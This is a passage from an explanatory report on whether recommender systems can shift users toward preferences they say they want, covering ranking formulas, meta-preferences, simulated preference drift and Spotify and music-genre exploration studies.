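# User-directed preference change in recommender systems: whether recommenders can move users toward the preferences they say they want

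## What it means for a recommender to change a preference, and for a user to want the change

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees from a much larger set. Recommenders fill the feeds on TikTok and Instagram, the rows of films on Netflix and many of the playlists on Spotify. Suppose a user watches short comedy clips every night but wishes they enjoyed documentaries. They have tried a few, but got bored after ten minutes and went back to the clips. User-directed preference change would mean that the user tells the recommender about this wish, the recommender uses that wish to choose items, and weeks or months later the user enjoys documentaries more than before.

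Whether recommenders can move users toward the preferences they say they want is mostly an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what counts as a preference. Ordinary feeds use a rather thin notion of preference.

### How a feed gets its order

Platforms keep most details of their recommenders private, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the general design, drawing on company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. The platform first removes items that break its rules. Billions of items can still remain, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), so the next step, called candidate generation, uses an algorithm that needs little computation to select perhaps 500 that might interest the user. On services where people follow accounts, the candidates are mostly recent posts from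 those accounts. Elsewhere, a smaller, faster version of the main ranking model picks them. The main model then scores every candidate, and the platform sorts them by score. Finally, a re-ranking step adjusts the order to keep the list from being too repetitive. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalizes successive posts from the same account.

A user's wish to see documentaries can go unmet as early as candidate generation. If the lightweight algorithm used at that stage predicts that the user has little interest in documentaries, it will not pass any on to be scored.

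The score itself is usually a weighted sum of predictions about engagement, meaning behaviour that the platform records and can optimise, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, prints a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues, whose engagement terms are:

score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time)

P(like) is the probability that this user will like this item if the platform shows it. A machine-learning model estimates it from the past behaviour of the user and of similar users. The weights represent how much the platform values each kind of response. Besides these engagement terms, the full formula subtracts points for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait.

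In an invented example, a comedy clip has a 0.20 chance of a like, 0.02 of a comment and 0.03 of a share, and an expected viewing time of 0.5 minutes. Its score is (1 × 0.20) + (3 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.03) + (4 × 0.5) = 2.56. A documentary with chances of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.02 and an expected viewing time of 0.2 minutes scores (1 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.01) + (10 × 0.02) + (4 × 0.2) = 1.13, so the clip is ranked first. Two users with the same history would get these same scores even if only one of them wished to enjoy documentaries.

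The weights that a real recommender gives to different user actions differ mainly in size. X, formerly Twitter, released its ranking code and weights in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report reprinted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today lists 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link, against −43 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, explains that these weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and that rare actions need large weights to matter at all. One report therefore does not cancel 468 likes. The model makes about sixty such predictions per post. Viewing time counts for 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds of expected viewing adds as much as a like predicted with certainty. X also keeps changing the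 weights. By December 2026 a like was weighted 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72, according to the commentator Peter Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

### Why the score cannot tell a welcome liking from a regretted one

Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at the next for twelve seconds. The viewer may enjoy videos of the second kind and want more. Or the video may have only caught their eye, and they may have no preference between the two kinds, think the second kind is a waste of time and prefer the first, or think both are a waste and want something else. They may have hated every second, or they may have stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them. The platform records twelve seconds of viewing in all six cases. A person who wishes they enjoyed documentaries probably fits one of the middle cases, where the viewer thinks the video is a waste of time, but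 the recommender would naturally respond by showing another clip.

Brown takes this argument from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that nobody can reliably infer a person's preferences from their actions. In Brown's example, someone watching a smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

More data helps in part, because the effect of the talking spouse averages out over a thousand nights. But it does not reveal regret, because a person who regrets the clips and watches them anyway leaves the same record as a person who is happy with them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that nobody can work out both a person's preferences and how rational the person is from behaviour alone, without first making normative assumptions, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising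 the importance of preference change*. Watching clips night after night is equally consistent with preferring clips and choosing well or preferring documentaries and choosing badly.

Behavioural signals may also be biased toward impulse. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that they over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so models trained on them learn what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection. Anwar and Hardt have formalised a similar gap between what tempts users and what serves their long-term interests. As *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises their result, a recommender can exploit this gap by steering people toward options with high engagement and low satisfaction. Viewing time seems to be the signal most prone to this problem. When Twitter published an earlier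 version of its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute praised it for apparently not predicting whether users would pause on a post, arguing that such predictions amplify material people cannot help staring at. The 2026 code does include viewing time, but at a low weight.

Feeds do take some account of what users say. X gives heavy weight to its "not interested" button, and the Knight First Amendment Institute approved of this because users can improve their feeds by pressing it. But the button is little help to the person with the clips, who is interested in them tonight and, if they press it at all, will probably press it on a dull documentary. Even a platform that let them type out their wish would still collect clicks and viewing time, and *Compass* (2026) describes how those signals keep pulling a feed away from what its user has explicitly asked for.

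### Preferences, and preferences about preferences

A first-order preference is what a person likes or is drawn to now, here the clips. The two usual ways to learn it are to ask the person, which gives a stated preference, and to infer it from their choices, which gives a revealed preference. Recommender engineers similarly distinguish explicit from implicit feedback, though they do not all classify actions the same way. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) counts forwarding an item as implicit, while Thorburn and colleagues call sharing explicit.

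Netflix offers the best-known example of a difference between what people say they like and what they watch. In 2017 it replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs up or down. Todd Yellin, Netflix's vice-president of product, explained that a member might give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film, yet watch the Sandler film ten times more often (Tubefilter, *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings*, 2017). Thumbs also drew 200% more ratings than stars in the company's tests, according to MacRumors (2017). Yellin considered viewing the better guide, and it probably is for predicting what a member will play next. Franklin and colleagues say that much of the industry has moved away from ratings for this reason. Stated preferences also have known faults, since people misreport what they like and the wording of a question can change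 the answer.

Still, the five stars may record a judgement of quality, or a wish to be someone who watches such films, rather than an error. Such a wish is different from liking the films. It is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the same distinction for desires, between wanting something and wanting to want it. Brown's account of the authentic self starts from this distinction.

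Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, cross the two levels in a small table:

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having that attitude** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **Dislikes having that attitude** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Their example of a guilty pleasure is a film that someone enjoys while wishing they didn't. Someone who dislikes exercise, and dislikes that about themselves, has a guilty hatred. The person with the clips may well have both, with the clips as a guilty pleasure and documentaries as a guilty hatred, though documentaries only bore them. An engagement score reflects whether someone likes an item (the columns of this table) but not whether they want to like it (the rows).

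The table describes attitudes at one moment, and Ashton and Franklin add a distinction about the future. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. They call this kind of wish a conative preference, and what the person wishes to come to like is the target preference. Such a wish differs from disapproving of a taste because, as they point out, having a guilty pleasure does not imply wanting to be rid of it. A recommender could easily confuse the two. If it is told that a user feels bad about the clips, it might remove them, even though the user would like to keep the clips and enjoy documentaries as well.

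Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant on the corner may change what a person wants for dinner without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. This stability is useful because a recommender can hardly steer toward a target that changes every evening. But Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. A passing remark about documentaries, for example, is a poor reason to overhaul someone's recommendations. They add that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than in calm reflection.

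Users can also care about how their preferences are changed, and Franklin and colleagues call this a preference-change preference. The person with the clips might welcome a documentary placed between two clips but object if the service deliberately picked duller clips to make the documentary look good. Ashton and Franklin would even have the recommender ask for consent before it shows anything likely to shift a preference.

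### What the user was shown, what they did and what they came to like

Suppose a user says they want to like documentaries more, and a month later documentaries make up a third of their feed. That is a change in exposure, which a platform can produce in an afternoon. If the user also watches more documentaries, their behaviour has changed, but perhaps only because clips have become harder to find. Their preference has shifted only if they now like documentaries more than they did. The easiest way to check is to hold exposure fixed, either by offering the same mixed menu before and after and seeing what they pick, or by asking both times how much they enjoy the same few films.

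Franklin and colleagues propose a causal framework in which a person's surroundings, behaviour and abilities all shape what the person likes, and behaviour and liking influence each other. People often do a thing first and come to like it afterwards. They also tend to prefer what they find easy, so someone who gets used to following an hour-long argument may enjoy documentaries more for that reason alone. A recommender might therefore bring about the change a user wants by altering what the user is shown, which leads them to watch different things and then to like them. But each of these steps can fail, so evidence that a recommender changed what a user was shown is only weak evidence that it changed what the user likes.

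The last link is particularly hard to observe when a recommender keeps retraining on data from its users. Ashton and Franklin observe that if its predictions improve, the system may have learned more about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have led them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Predictable users are easier to serve, so a recommender optimised for engagement has an incentive to shape their behaviour in this way, whether or not anyone intended it.

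Preference discovery is a further complication, because a recommender can seem to change a preference when it has only revealed it. The BBC journalist Ellie House has described realising that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Brown treats this as a case of self-knowledge, in which the recommendations helped House notice something about herself but did not create it. On a smaller scale, a person who "doesn't like documentaries" may love one about deep-sea fish at once because it suits a taste they already had.

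In principle, timing can distinguish discovering a preference from changing one. High enjoyment at the first encounter suggests discovery, while enjoyment of comparable films that starts low and climbs over several weeks suggests change. In practice the distinction is less clear because, as Brown concedes, some preferences take shape only when someone asks about them. A study that measures liking only once, at the end, cannot distinguish discovery from change.

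### Measuring movement toward the target

We can now state the question as a measurement. None of the works above uses the measure below, which this report introduces to compare very different cases on a common scale.

Put the liking for documentaries on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *m* be the target the user names at the start. Let *c* be where a user ends up under the comparison condition, which is whatever feed the user would otherwise have had, and *u* where a user ends up under the user-directed recommender. The benefit is the distance that remains in the first case minus the distance that remains in the second:

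benefit = |*m* − *c*| − |*m* − *u*|

If the target is 0.6, a comparison user who ends at 0.25 is 0.35 short and a treated user who ends at 0.35 is 0.25 short, so the benefit is the difference, 0.10. A negative benefit would mean that the user-directed recommender left people further from their target than the ordinary feed did.

The formula leaves out the starting point, so the same benefit of 0.10 can describe different outcomes. If both users began at 0.30, the treated user moved toward documentaries while the comparison user drifted away. If both began at 0.40, both drifted away, but the treated user did so more slowly. Slowing a drift has some value, but it is not what the person with the clips asked for, so a good study would also report the starting point.

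The measured benefit also depends on the feed used for comparison. A recommender might do well against a feed that pushes clips hard but show no benefit against one that lists new items by date. Nobody can live through the same month under two feeds, so a real study has to randomly assign people to one feed or the other and compare averages. It should calculate each person's distance from their target before averaging. If two people with a target of 0.6 end at 0.4 and 0.8, their average liking is exactly 0.6, even though each is 0.2 away from the target.

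The hardest part is measuring *c* and *u*. They stand for liking, but studies often have only viewing records or the make-up of the feed, which can move toward the target while liking stays the same. The measure also doesn't capture endorsement after the fact, so researchers have to ask users who reached 0.6 whether they are glad of the change. To find out whether a shift lasts, researchers need to measure both groups again some time after the treated users have gone back to the ordinary feed.

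## A simulation in which users state the preferences they want

*What do you want to want?* (2022), a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, simulated users who could tell a recommender how they wanted their preferences to change. The recommender combined these meta-preferences with its own predictions of what each user liked. The simulated users' preferences shifted in the directions they wanted, but the recommender became less accurate, and both the recommendations and the preferences became much more homogeneous. The thesis's public abstract gives no numbers or equations, so the size of the shifts and the rule that produced them are unclear. However, the simulation's software shows the assumptions that any study of this kind has to make.

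### How a simulated user acquires a taste

The thesis used T-RECS, a free Python package for simulating recommenders, which Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues introduced in *T-RECS* (2021). The package stores each user's actual preferences separately from the recommender's predictions of them. Both are lists of numbers, which might represent how much the user likes documentaries, comedy and so on. At each step, the recommender scores every item by comparing its attributes with the user's predicted preferences, then shows the user the highest-scoring items, sometimes with a few random ones mixed in. The user picks one according to their actual preferences, and the recommender updates its predictions. The thesis used content-based recommenders, which learn from the attributes of the items a user picks.

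In the thesis, the recommender's predicted preferences incorporated users' meta-preferences, so it treated users as if they already had some of the taste they wanted. This probably explains the loss of accuracy. Accuracy is often measured by how closely predicted scores match actual ones. A recommender does worse on this measure when it predicts a liking for documentaries that the user doesn't have yet, even if the user asked it to.

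Changing the predictions changes only what users see. Their actual preferences stay fixed unless the researcher adds a rule for changing them. T-RECS's *Source code for components.users* includes such a rule, a setting called "drift" that runs from 0 to 1. After a user picks an item, their preferences turn toward that item's attributes by the chosen amount. At 1 they line up with the item completely, and at 0, the default, they never change. The thesis may have used this setting or a rule of its own, but its users' preferences could shift only because the simulation included such a rule.

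With this setting, users' preferences move toward the items they pick, which may differ from most of what they see. By default, users pick the item they like best from the list they are shown. Someone who loves clips and sees nine clips and one documentary will pick a clip and drift further toward clips. To move this user toward documentaries, the recommender has to offer a list where even the item they like best is closer to documentaries than their current taste is.

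### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the results depend on the drift rule. It is simpler than T-RECS because taste follows whatever the feed shows.

Let x be the documentary share of a user's taste, which starts at 0.2, and let m be the target, 0.6. The feed shows a share r that lies between the two:

r = (1 − k)x + km

Here k is the weight the recommender gives to the user's wish. At k = 0 the feed mirrors current taste, and at k = 1 it shows the target mix straight away. With k = 0.5, the first feed contains 40% documentaries. Taste then moves a fraction a of the way toward what the feed showed:

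new x = x + a(r − x)

Since r − x equals k(m − x), each step closes a fraction ak of the gap between taste and target, which is 5% here with a = 0.1. After 20 steps, 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the original gap of 0.40 remains. That is 0.14, so x is about 0.46. A feed that mirrored the user's taste throughout would have left x at 0.2, so the benefit, on the measure from the previous section, is 0.26. If the recommender then stops steering and mirrors the user's taste, that taste stays at 0.46 permanently.

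Now suppose that people also tend to return to the taste they started with, x0:

new x = x + a(r − x) − b(x − x0)

With b = 0.05, the two pulls balance at x = 0.4, halfway to the target, where each step moves taste 0.01 toward the target and 0.01 back. Once the steering stops, only the backward pull remains, so taste falls to 0.27 after another 20 steps and eventually to 0.2. Raising k to 1 would move the balance point only to 0.47. To hold taste at the target of 0.6, the feed would have to show 80% documentaries indefinitely.

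Whether the change lasts therefore depends on a single term, which the researcher can include or leave out.

### What psychology suggests about exposure

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should base such rules on experimental evidence about how people respond to what they see. Two of the effects they model have the same form as the equations above.

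The drift toward the feed corresponds to mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after encountering them more often. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, people repeatedly saw pictures of made-up products with different proportions. Each extra exposure raised their rating of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03. That could be a problem for user-directed change, because a person who has asked to learn to like documentaries knows that documentaries are outside their usual taste. If the drift rate *a* fell in the same proportion, to 0.015, taste in the example would reach only 0.26 after 20 steps.

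A platform could use mere exposure to serve its own interests as easily as a user's. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that ignored what the user wished to like and kept pushing the user's taste in whatever direction it had last moved. It achieved higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard recommender.

The pull back to the starting taste corresponds to hedonic adaptation, in which people's satisfaction returns to a baseline after a change. In the studies that Curmei and colleagues cite, people's happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale over three days, and their happiness with a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute in. These periods are much shorter than months of viewing, and the studies show enjoyment of one object fading, which is not quite the same as an old taste coming back. The result also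 depends heavily on the strength of the pull. Curmei and colleagues set it to 0.01 in their own simulations, without fitting it to data, and with that value the example settles at 0.53 instead of 0.4.

The song result fits habituation at least as well. Habituation is the weakening of a response with repetition. In the example, *a* could shrink by 10% at every step, and taste would then stall at 0.36 however long the steering continued. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, also let users' sensitivity to recommendations fade, on the grounds that early experiences shape preferences most. Sensitivity fades more slowly in their model, so taste in the example would keep moving slowly toward 0.6.

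Exposure can also make people like content less. Curmei and colleagues' third effect is operant conditioning, in which taste moves toward content that people enjoy more than they expected and away from content they enjoy less than expected. The expectation is based on people's own recent ratings. Someone used to good comedy clips might find a documentary disappointing and like documentaries less afterwards. A recommender could therefore make documentaries more appealing by showing duller clips first, the tactic that the user in the previous section might object to. The evidence for this effect is weaker, because the simulated users swung between enthusiasm and boredom, a pattern that Curmei and colleagues did not find in the psychological literature.

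Lankireddy and colleagues describe another possibility, biased assimilation, in which people accept recommendations close to their current views and reject the rest. A feed closer to the user's current taste might then work better than one further away. If the user in the example ignored any feed more than 0.1 away from their taste, k = 0.5 would have no effect, because the first feed would be 0.2 away. With k = 0.2, their taste would reach 0.33 in 20 steps.

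Reactance, the urge to resist pressure that seems to threaten one's freedom, would make *a* negative. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models something close to it. Its users become less likely to click once their opinions have drifted too far from where they began, and when they don't click, they are pulled back more strongly toward their original opinions. If both the recommendations and the opinions of people around them are far enough from those original opinions, they eventually stop clicking almost entirely. But these users only withdraw, whereas reactance would push their opinions away from the recommendations. They also want to protect their original opinions, while the person with the clips wants to change. That person may be less inclined to resist because they chose the target, though they could still resent a feed full of documentaries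 when they're tired in the evening.

The table shows how the example turns out under four of these assumptions, with k = 0.5 throughout.

| Assumed response | Taste after 20 steps | If steering never stops | If steering stops after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure (a = 0.1) | 0.46 | Approaches 0.60 | Stays at 0.46 |
| Habituation (a starts at 0.1 and shrinks 10% a step) | 0.34 | Stalls at 0.36 | Stays at 0.34 |
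| Mere exposure with return to baseline (b = 0.05) | 0.38 | Settles at 0.40 | Returns to 0.20 |
| Reactance (a = −0.02) | 0.11 | Falls to 0 | Stays at 0.11 |

### Why the simulated users became more alike

Homogenisation is the thesis's most surprising result, because one might expect people with different wishes to grow apart. In the worked example without the backward pull, two users start at 0.1 and 0.5 and both aim for 0.6. After 20 steps, the distance between them has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.14. If they had different targets, the distance between them would approach the distance between the targets. So if the users in the thesis had similar targets, that alone could have made them more alike.

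Researchers have also found homogenisation in simulations where users have no meta-preferences. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, traced it to a feedback loop in which recommenders learn from choices that earlier recommendations influenced, and users behave more alike with each round. Users who got less value from the system tended to be more homogenised. Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, propose that recommendations give people information about items they are unsure of, which leads many of them to the same parts of the catalogue, so their behaviour converges even if their underlying preferences stay the same. According to *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024), many other studies attribute homogenisation to a bias toward popular items.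 Popularity is a less likely cause in the thesis, because its content-based recommenders match items to users by the items' attributes.

The drift rule itself may contribute to making users alike. Curmei and colleagues showed random items to a simulated user whose taste moved toward whatever it was shown (the mere-exposure effect), and that taste eventually fluctuated around the middle of the catalogue. Under their equation, the same would happen to users with other starting tastes. Yet drift doesn't always make users alike. In Lankireddy and colleagues' analysis, taste also moves toward recommendations, but a recommender that sticks closely to its current best guesses can polarise users.

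How researchers measure similarity between users can also change the result. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) found this in *Simulation as Experiment*, when they used T-RECS to replicate the work of Chaney and colleagues. For pairs of similar users, they divided the number of items both had picked by the number either had picked. They compared each recommender with an ideal one that knew everyone's true preferences. When they paired users by true preferences, the content-based recommender homogenised people less than the ideal one did. In a version that differed by one line of code, they paired users by the algorithm's estimates of their preferences, as Chaney and colleagues had, and the content-based recommender homogenised people more than the ideal one did.

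The timing of the measurement also matters. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners, starting from real purchase and listening records. When they compared users at the end of the simulation, those who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied consumption. But when they kept how often users followed recommendations fixed and tracked them over time, each person's consumption became less varied under every recommender they tried. Some studies call this narrowing within one person "homogenisation", though it can happen without people becoming more like each other.

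It is not always a loss when users become more alike. If two people both want to enjoy documentaries and come to do so, they grow more similar by getting what they wanted. It would be worse if they became similar but ended up far from the preferences they wanted. The thesis concludes that user-directed change is not a complete solution because it focuses too narrowly on individual satisfaction.

### What the simulation can establish

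Winecoff and colleagues distinguish simulations that reproduce a real system from simulations that test a theory. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working physical model of San Francisco Bay, calibrated it with measurements from the bay, and used it to predict the effects of a proposed dam. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, by contrast, looked little like a real city but showed that one simple preference about neighbours was enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods.

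The thesis seems closer to Schelling's model. The thesis showed that adding people's wishes to a recommender's predictions can move them toward their targets, provided their tastes respond as the simulation assumes. This was not guaranteed, because users might have kept picking clips from mixed lists. The loss of accuracy and the homogenisation are also useful warnings about what to measure in a real system.

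In a simulation, unlike in a real study, a researcher can directly observe what a user likes and put the same user through two different feeds. According to *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021), neither static data nor live systems readily let researchers change one thing at a time like this.

But a simulation of this kind cannot show how far real people's tastes would move, or whether they would be happy with the result. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) cautions against assuming that a recommender that performs well in simulation will also perform well in the real world. The caution applies strongly here, because the size, duration and even direction of people's response to exposure are all assumptions. Lankireddy and colleagues note that Carroll and colleagues have proposed estimating that response from data. But testing whether people can come to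 like what they have chosen to like requires experiments with people, such as one in which listeners picked a genre of music they wanted to learn to enjoy.

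## Listeners who chose a music genre they wanted to learn to like

Music suits these experiments because a song takes only a few minutes to try and streaming services record what people play. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022), several hundred Spotify users picked a genre to explore and received playlists from it for six weeks. By the end, the songs they played most were slightly closer to that genre. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025), which reports a much smaller experiment, found that listeners ended up more positive about a chosen genre when the recommendations moved toward it gradually. Both studies tested real people with genres they had chosen themselves, but neither clearly shows that anyone's taste changed.

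### Six weeks with a chosen genre

Liang and Willemsen recruited active Spotify users through the survey site Prolific and paid them £1 a session. In the first of four sessions, participants chose one genre from a list of 13, including jazz, reggae, country and classical. The list put the genres furthest from each person's listening at the top, to encourage bolder choices. Most people chose from the upper part of the list, and classical was the most popular genre.

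Participants were told to pick a genre they were curious about and "would like to know better". That is a weaker wish than wanting to like the genre, since someone can be curious about jazz without wanting to love it. Some participants probably did want to develop a taste for the genre they picked, while others just wanted to hear something different.

The tool gave each song in the chosen genre two scores. The personalised score measured how well the song matched the listener's most-played tracks on four features that Spotify calculates from the audio: energy, danceability, acousticness and valence (how positive the music sounds). The representative score measured how well it matched typical tracks of the genre. The tool then mixed the two:

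score = w × personalised score + (1 − w) × representative score

In an invented example, a dance-music fan picks classical. A lively orchestral piece might score 0.9 for personalisation and 0.3 for representativeness, and a slow string quartet 0.3 and 0.9. With the personalisation weight w at 0.8, the orchestral piece gets 0.78 and the quartet 0.42. With w at 0.2, those totals swap. The researchers randomly gave each person a first playlist with w at either 0.2 or 0.8.

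From the second session on, listeners set w themselves with a slider, and the tool saved a new playlist to their Spotify account each time. People whose first playlist had been the more representative one set w about 0.08 lower in the second session. After that, the effect of the starting value faded, and the average setting ended around 0.6, slightly toward the personalised end. Some participants could see their earlier playlists' positions on a chart of the four features, but this didn't keep them close to those positions.

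The analysis covers 338 people who finished the first two sessions, of whom 251 finished all four. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers did not invite back several people who had spent very little time with the tool, so the later results describe the more engaged participants.

Even these listeners used the playlists less over time. After the first session, 86% said they had listened to the playlist at least twice, compared with 55% after the third. The share who deleted at least one song rose from 1.1% to 9.5%. Participants found the later playlists more personalised and slightly more helpful for exploring the genre, but no more satisfying. The lack of a rise in satisfaction is only weak evidence that they weren't coming to like the genre, because the playlists kept changing as people moved the slider.

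### Why the top tracks may have moved

Spotify's record of each person's top tracks provides more objective evidence. Liang and Willemsen averaged the four audio features over those tracks, did the same for the chosen genre, and measured the distance between the two averages. The distance shrank by an average of 0.0339 between the first and last sessions, which was statistically significant.

This is a small shift. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, so a listener might start 0.5 away from the genre and finish about 0.47 away, 7% closer. If the test included all 251 listeners, the reported statistics imply that shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.10, three times the average shift, so many listeners probably stayed where they were or moved away from the genre.

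The study had no group without the tool, so the benefit defined earlier cannot be calculated, and Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the tool or something else caused the change. Listeners would probably have moved somewhat toward the genre anyway. The list steered them to genres far from their recent listening, which fluctuates, so someone who picked classical after an unusual month of dance music would tend to drift back a little without help. People who are curious about classical music may also well play some within a few weeks on their own.

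The assigned listening is an even simpler explanation. The researchers asked participants to play the playlists, and participants did so in the same Spotify accounts that supplied the top tracks. For the listener who starts 0.5 away, replacing 10 of 150 top tracks with songs typical of the genre would move the average by about 0.033, almost exactly the shift in the study. A listener could produce that shift by playing the assigned songs without liking them.

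Two other findings fit this explanation. People who used Spotify two to five times a week moved an estimated 0.08 further than daily users. Liang and Willemsen point out that the same amount of assigned listening makes up a larger part of a light user's record. Participants who used a playlist to find more music in the genre most often did so through Spotify's own recommendations, which respond to what is in a playlist. Spotify may therefore have added to the exposure that the researchers started.

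In the study's one randomised comparison that bears on top tracks, listeners whose first playlist was the more representative one moved further toward the genre than those who began with the personalised one. Curiosity and natural drift should have affected both groups equally, so the content of the first playlist probably influenced what people were playing weeks later. But songs from the middle of a genre move the average of a listener's top tracks further toward it than songs from its edge, even if the listener enjoys them no more, so the result is good evidence that behaviour changed but weak evidence that liking did. Top tracks from two months after the last playlist would have been more informative, because by then nobody would have been asking participants to play anything.

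### Gradual routes into a genre

A recommender that introduces a new genre has to weigh songs that suit the listener against songs that represent the genre. In *Personalized recommendations for music genre exploration* (2019), an earlier single-session study by the same two researchers, people found recommendations more helpful when they both suited the listener and represented the genre. But if the genre is far from what a listener knows, few songs will meet both criteria. Nonnemaker and colleagues tried to get around this by starting with music the listener already liked outside the genre and moving toward the genre in steps.

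The system works on a map of songs from XITE, a music video service based in Amsterdam. The map places similar songs close together, based on genre labels, playlists made by experts, users' likes and plays, and the sound of the songs. Each song is linked to its 10 nearest neighbours. A participant picks 20 songs they enjoy and a target genre. Because one person may like both country and hip-hop, and hip-hop contains several styles, the system selects several songs central to the participant's taste and several central to the target genre. It then finds the shortest chain of links from each starting song to each target song, and lengthens or trims the chains until all have the same number of steps.

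Participants heard 20 songs in each of six rounds. The songs came from near the start of the paths in round one and from the end in round six. No one could know in advance whether a particular listener would rather reach country through folk or through rock, so the system chose paths using a method called Thompson sampling.

For each path, the system keeps a probability distribution over how much the listener will enjoy it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distribution starts as Beta(1, 1), which treats every value as equally likely. In each round, the system draws one random value from each path's distribution and plays songs from the 20 paths with the highest values. A path with a good record usually gets a high value. A path with little record has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high value too, and the system keeps trying it until there is enough feedback to judge it.

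Each response then updates all the paths, including those the listener has not heard. If s is the similarity between the song just played and another path's song at the same step, that path's distribution changes like this:

like: Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + s, β)

dislike: Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α, β + s)

The mean is α / (α + β). A like with similarity 0.8 moves an untested path from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(1.8, 1), raising its expected enjoyment from 0.50 to 0.64. A dislike would instead lower it to 0.36. The path that supplied the liked song has a similarity of 1 and rises to 0.67. Sharing feedback between paths matters when the system has only 120 songs to learn from, and in the researchers' simulations it found a listener's best paths faster than updating one path at a time. The feedback affects only the route, so a listener who disliked everything in round three would still move on toward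 the genre in round four.

Nonnemaker and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three versions. The first went straight to the target genre and stayed there, the second followed randomly chosen gradual paths to it, and the third used feedback to choose among gradual paths. Twenty-one people finished. The table combines the published results with the counts of liked target songs that *Enabling Targeted Music Exploration with Interactive Recommendations* (Nonnemaker, 2024) gives for the same experiment.

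| Average per person | Immediate jump (6 people) | Gradual, random paths (8 people) | Gradual, with feedback (7 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked, out of 120 | 14.33 | 42.25 | 47.71 |
| Target-genre songs liked | 14.33 | 9.63 | 14.00 |
| Likes per target-genre song heard | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Final affinity for the genre (1 to 7) | 1.94 | 4.58 | 5.19 |
| Helpfulness (1 to 7) | 3.39 | 5.00 | 6.10 |

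The two gradual groups combined reached an average final affinity of 4.87, compared with 1.94 for the immediate-jump group, and liked 34% of the target songs they heard, compared with 12%. Both differences were statistically significant. Feedback seemed to help further on every measure in the table, but none of those differences was significant. With groups of seven and eight people, only a very large effect would have reached significance.

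In the first round, the jump group felt more affinity for the genre than the other groups. Its affinity rose in the second round but then fell quickly, while affinity in the gradual groups kept rising. This may explain an apparent conflict with Liang and Willemsen, who found that participants who had chosen a distant genre were more satisfied after a week with the representative playlist than with the personalised one. Listeners may enjoy going straight to a genre's most representative songs for a while but find it tiresome after 60 songs.

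On the gradual routes, likes fell as the songs became less familiar. Nonnemaker also reports that in the middle rounds participants felt less in control and found it harder to see why they were getting these songs, perhaps because many fit neither their own taste nor the target genre. In the last two rounds, likes recovered in the group with feedback but kept falling in the group without it. If that pattern holds in a larger study, feedback would be most useful near the end, where it can lead listeners to the part of the genre that suits them.

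### How far to trust the comparison

The total number of likes is the least informative result, because listeners who start with music they already enjoy will like songs whether or not they come to like the target genre. The gradual groups liked 44.80 songs on average, but only 11.67 of those, about a quarter, were in the target genre. The jump group liked slightly more songs in the target genre, 14.33.

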